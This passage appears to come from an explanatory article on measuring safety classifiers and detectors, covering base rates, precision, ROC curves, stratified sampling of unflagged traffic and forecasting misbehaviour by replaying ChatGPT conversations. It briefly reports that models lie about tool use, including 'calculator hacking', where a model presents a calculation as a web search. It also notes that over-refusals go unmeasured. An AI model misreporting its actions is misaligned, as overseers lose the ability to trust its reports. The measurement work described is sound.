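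Public statistics are no substitute, because the number of reports that child protection hotlines receive depends on how much companies detect and report, as ROOST points out. It may rise with better tools even if there is no more abuse. Outsiders can't simply collect their own test images either, because possessing or creating child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States. OpenAI says this makes it illegal to probe AI models with such material, even with simulated images. OpenAI relied on the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hotline, for help training and testing its classifier.

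False alarms, by contrast, often come to light without any study because the people they affect complain. When ChatGPT issues one of its new warnings about attempts to find abusive material, it removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, which a wrongly flagged user will notice. Someone whose harmful request goes through has no reason to report it. An operator who adjusts thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to pass more requests over time, unless a scandal or a legal duty leads them to be stricter. Loosening Fable 5's biology safeguards after complaints may have been entirely right, but the complaints could only have been a reason to flag less.

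### Detectors of AI-written essays

Reviewers can at least confirm an abusive image by looking at it. When a school uses software to detect AI-written essays, it may never have a reliable way to check even the flagged ones, because a teacher can't tell who wrote an essay by reading it, and a student's denial doesn't settle the matter.

The base rate matters here too, although AI-written essays can be common. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 85% of AI-written essays and 1% of students' own. About 3% of the students it flags are innocent in a course where 30% of essays are AI-written, but about 37% are innocent where only 2% of essays are. The school usually doesn't know what share of essays are AI-written. It can't estimate this by counting confirmed flags, as an image platform can, because confessions and disciplinary findings are poor evidence of guilt.

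False alarms also add up for a student who writes many essays. If they come from a trait of writing style, the same few students get flagged repeatedly, and a teacher may take the third flag as proof even though it only repeats the first mistake.

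## Tests that reveal a lean

Publishing a detector's two error rates separately can reveal its lean, but the law does not always require this. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes online platforms report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that a filter can have high overall accuracy while missing most toxic comments. They built a crude filter that removes comments containing any of ten words typical of toxic comments. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified almost 95% of the comments correctly but removed only 33% of the toxic ones. Removing nothing would have been correct for 94% of the comments. Wei and colleagues want platforms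 to report precision and the detection rate instead.

### Projecting precision

Because precision depends on the base rate, a developer should report precision at several base rates. Suppose a new detector misses 16 of 200 harmful messages and flags 6 of 200 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 92%, its false alarm rate is 3% and its balanced accuracy is 94.5%. The table's last column uses the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate, 1.1% to 6.4%.

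| Base rate | Harmful messages caught per million | Harmless messages flagged per million | Precision | Range of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460,000 | 15,000 | 97% | 93–99% |
| 10% | 92,000 | 27,000 | 77% | 61–90% |
| 1% | 9,200 | 29,700 | 24% | 13–46% |
| 0.1% | 920 | 29,970 | 3% | 1–8% |

This detector seems to lean slightly towards passing messages, since it made more misses than false alarms. With no lean, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. Even so, at a base rate of 1%, most of its flags are wrong. An operator who doesn't know the base rate can read several rows, or average over a range of base rates as described earlier.

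The projection will probably overstate the false alarms if the 200 harmless messages were hard benign cases. Matched pairs also reveal a lean, but they are close calls, so their error rates do not belong in such a table either.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

A test with no false alarms at all proves less than one might expect. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent harmless messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

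(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, zero false alarms on 100 harmless messages shows only that the false alarm rate is below about 3%. If the rate were just under 3% and one message in 1,000 were harmful, only about 3% of the messages the new detector flagged would be harmful.

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs to run the detector on about 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.025%, half the limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time. With one false alarm, the tester would need about 9,500 messages to support the same claim.

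The developer does not need 6,000 harmful messages to match. A test with 200 harmful messages and 6,000 harmless ones is still balanced if the two rates are averaged, because each kind of case then gets equal weight. The extra harmless messages may also take little work to check. In a random sample of traffic where harm is very rare, nearly every message is harmless, so the tester has to read only the ones the detector flags.

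A random sample of this kind contains few hard cases, so a developer may want to add some, but should report them separately because a rate pooled from both samples would describe neither. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, does this for messages that refer back to something said much earlier. It has one sample that matches the traffic, in which such messages make up 3.4%, and another enriched with them. It calculates rates for the traffic only from the first sample.

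### The area under the ROC curve

If a detector gives scores, a tester can plot its detection rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. This plot is called the ROC curve.

The area under this curve, which Li and colleagues used to compare how well models recognise tests, reflects skill and not lean. In the bell-curve model,

area under the ROC curve = Φ(d′/√2)

The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the lean, c. A classifier with d′ = 3 has an area of 0.983 whether its threshold is at the midpoint, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%, or one standard deviation lower, with a false alarm rate of 31%.

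The area is also a poor guide to performance at the very low false alarm rates that an operator needs when harm is rare. The three invented classifiers below all have an area of 0.983, but they differ in how widely the scores of harmful cases spread relative to those of harmless ones.

| Spread of harmful scores | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% | Detection at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
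| Half as wide | 93% | 54% | 8% |
| Equally wide | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| Twice as wide | 94% | 89% | 80% |

Researchers who study attacks on privacy have faced the same problem. An attack that exposes one person in 1,000 with certainty can have the same area under the ROC curve as one that guesses slightly better than chance about everybody, though only the first is serious. Many of these researchers now report detection rates at false alarm rates of 0.1% or less. Some people want alignment researchers to do the same for detectors of deception and other misbehaviour, and to draw ROC curves on logarithmic axes so that readers can see the low rates.

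There is a strong case for reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false alarm rate when harm is rare, but doing so requires large tests. With 1,000 harmless messages, the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate depends on a single high-scoring message. The researcher also picks that threshold for the report, so the detection rate does not show how a product with a different threshold leans.

### Precision–recall curves

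A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (the detection rate) at every threshold. The usual advice is to prefer it, and the area under it, to the ROC curve when positive cases are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 1% looks small on a ROC curve, but the precision–recall curve shows the resulting precision, which is below 10%.

McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this advice as a general rule. They show that both areas depend on the same quantity. Use the score of each harmful case in turn as the threshold t, and find the false alarm rate there. With π for the base rate,

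ROC area = 1 − average of [false alarm rate at t]

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [false alarm rate at t / share of all cases flagged at t]

The division gives extra weight to high thresholds, where the detector flags few cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful. If the detector ranks a harmless message first and a harmful one second, swapping them raises the precision–recall area by 0.05. If the last harmful message ranks 100th, just behind a harmless one, swapping those two raises the precision–recall area by only 0.0001. Either swap raises the ROC area by 0.0001.

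McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the use, not on rarity alone. A drug developer who can test only the most promising molecules cares about the top of the ranking, as do moderators who have time for only the highest-scoring messages. In cancer screening, the patients with cancer who score low matter most, even though cancer is rare.

The precision–recall area can also favour one group of people over another. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly adjusting a model to increase its precision–recall area gave the first group most of the benefit, and in one version made the model worse at ranking the second. The effect was milder on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates.

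This argument seems right for choosing between models. An operator still needs to know the precision at the real base rate, but a precision–recall curve shows it only if the test set has that base rate. The area under the curve also does not depend on the threshold the product uses, so to see a lean, a reader needs that threshold marked on the curve.

### Replaying real conversations

Tests on real traffic already have the right base rate. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave by replaying ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the last reply. Another language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

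The results differ greatly from those of OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models fail. These are the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

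On the challenging prompts, the model failed 2.5 times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in real use, failures on sexual content were eight times as common.

The replayed conversations also predicted changes better than the challenging prompts did. They gave the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies,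 and the real rate was 35.2.

So far, the method has tested for a lean in only one direction, because none of the 20 categories counts unjustified refusals. A model that refused far more harmless requests could therefore look safer. OpenAI says the technique could measure any property of a model in use, which presumably includes unjustified refusals.

As with OpenAI's mental health estimates, small labelling errors could distort rates this low. If the grader wrongly marked one acceptable reply in 10,000 as unacceptable, those errors would account for most of the reported rate for violence. Comparing the forecast with real traffic after release might not reveal the mistake, because the same grader labels both.

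Privacy limits what the sample can represent. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data. They removed identifying details and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually cannot get such data. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for a rough outside check.

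OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Pernice and Aranguri partly address this limit in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They estimated how often a small model, Qwen 3 4B, does certain harmful things by also using a version with less safety training, which does them often. This took a thirtieth of the samples that simple counting would need.

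### Finding misses in unflagged traffic

A company can estimate its misses by labelling a random sample of unflagged messages, but Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a harmful share of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labels. They recommend stratified sampling, which needs fewer. A second classifier scores the unflagged messages, and the tester sorts them into groups by score, has people label a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size:

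share of unflagged messages that are harmful = Σ (Nₕ / N) × pₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of messages in group h, N is the number of unflagged messages, and pₕ is the harmful share of the sample from group h.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of a million messages, and reviewers confirm 600 of them. The tester divides the other 999,000 into three groups.

| Score from the second classifier | Messages | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated misses |
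|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 360 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives a harmful share of 0.045%, or 450 misses, so the estimated detection rate is 600/1,050, or 57%. Without the weights, 41 harmful messages among 3,000 would give an estimate of nearly 14,000 misses.

The zero in the last row is the weak point. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the low-scoring messages could be harmful, which would add 2,700 misses and lower the detection rate to 16%. If the tester labelled 10,000 of them and still found none harmful, there would be at most 270 more misses and the detection rate would be at least 45%, leaving aside the uncertainty in the other two groups. Labelling only suspicious messages would therefore be a mistake, especially if the second classifier misses the same kinds of messages as the first.

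The most efficient split gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times its standard deviation. Wei and colleagues estimate those deviations from a small pilot sample. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless one to each group's pilot, so that no group appears free of harm. In their simulation, the best design halved the number of labels needed. A poor second classifier makes this reduction smaller but doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide which messages are harmful.

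They also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit forums, where it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. Moderators had removed at most about 10% of the attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, calculated as if every removed comment were a personal attack. That assumption is especially doubtful for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

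*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model for labeling, which makes daily estimates practical. Any lean in that model matters most in the largest group. If the model wrongly marked 1% of the low-scoring messages in the example as harmful, it would add about 9,000 misses that never happened. The system checks the model's labels against a trusted set, but that set would have to be large to rule out an error rate this low.

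### From benchmark scores to deployment risk

Most safety benchmarks do not attempt to connect their scores to real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of tests passed or failed. They recommend calling such a result an "observed rate" rather than a probability, giving a confidence interval, and multiplying the failure rate by how common the problem is in use:

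expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused 80% of requests for sexual content and 79% of those involving violence or extremism. In WildChat, 5.9% of requests were for sexual content and 0.8% involved violence or extremism. Requests that the model fails to refuse would therefore be expected to make up 1.17% of all requests for sexual content and 0.16% for violence or extremism, a sevenfold difference that the refusal rates don't show. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat is not a representative sample and that their figures are meant only to show orders of magnitude.

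They also suggest multiplying by the severity of the harm. For example, they estimate that copyright violations would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users about $10,000 a year, using a typical court award of about $31,600 as the severity. But an expected cost should use the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull up. If awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that average is about 13 times the typical award, so the expected cost is also about 13 times their estimate.

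A model can fail far more often on hard test prompts than in deployment. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, more than 1,200 times its failure rate in real replies. Uncorrected failure rates on hard prompts therefore cannot be treated as a lower limit on the risk in deployment, with a safety margin added, as another suggestion proposes.

The formula for expected frequency also leaves out wrongful refusals, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect result. The frequency of wrongful refusals is the false alarm rate multiplied by the share of requests that are harmless. If Llama 3 wrongly refused 1% of the roughly 93% of requests that were of neither kind, that would be about 0.93% of all requests, nearly as many as the requests for sexual content that it failed to refuse.
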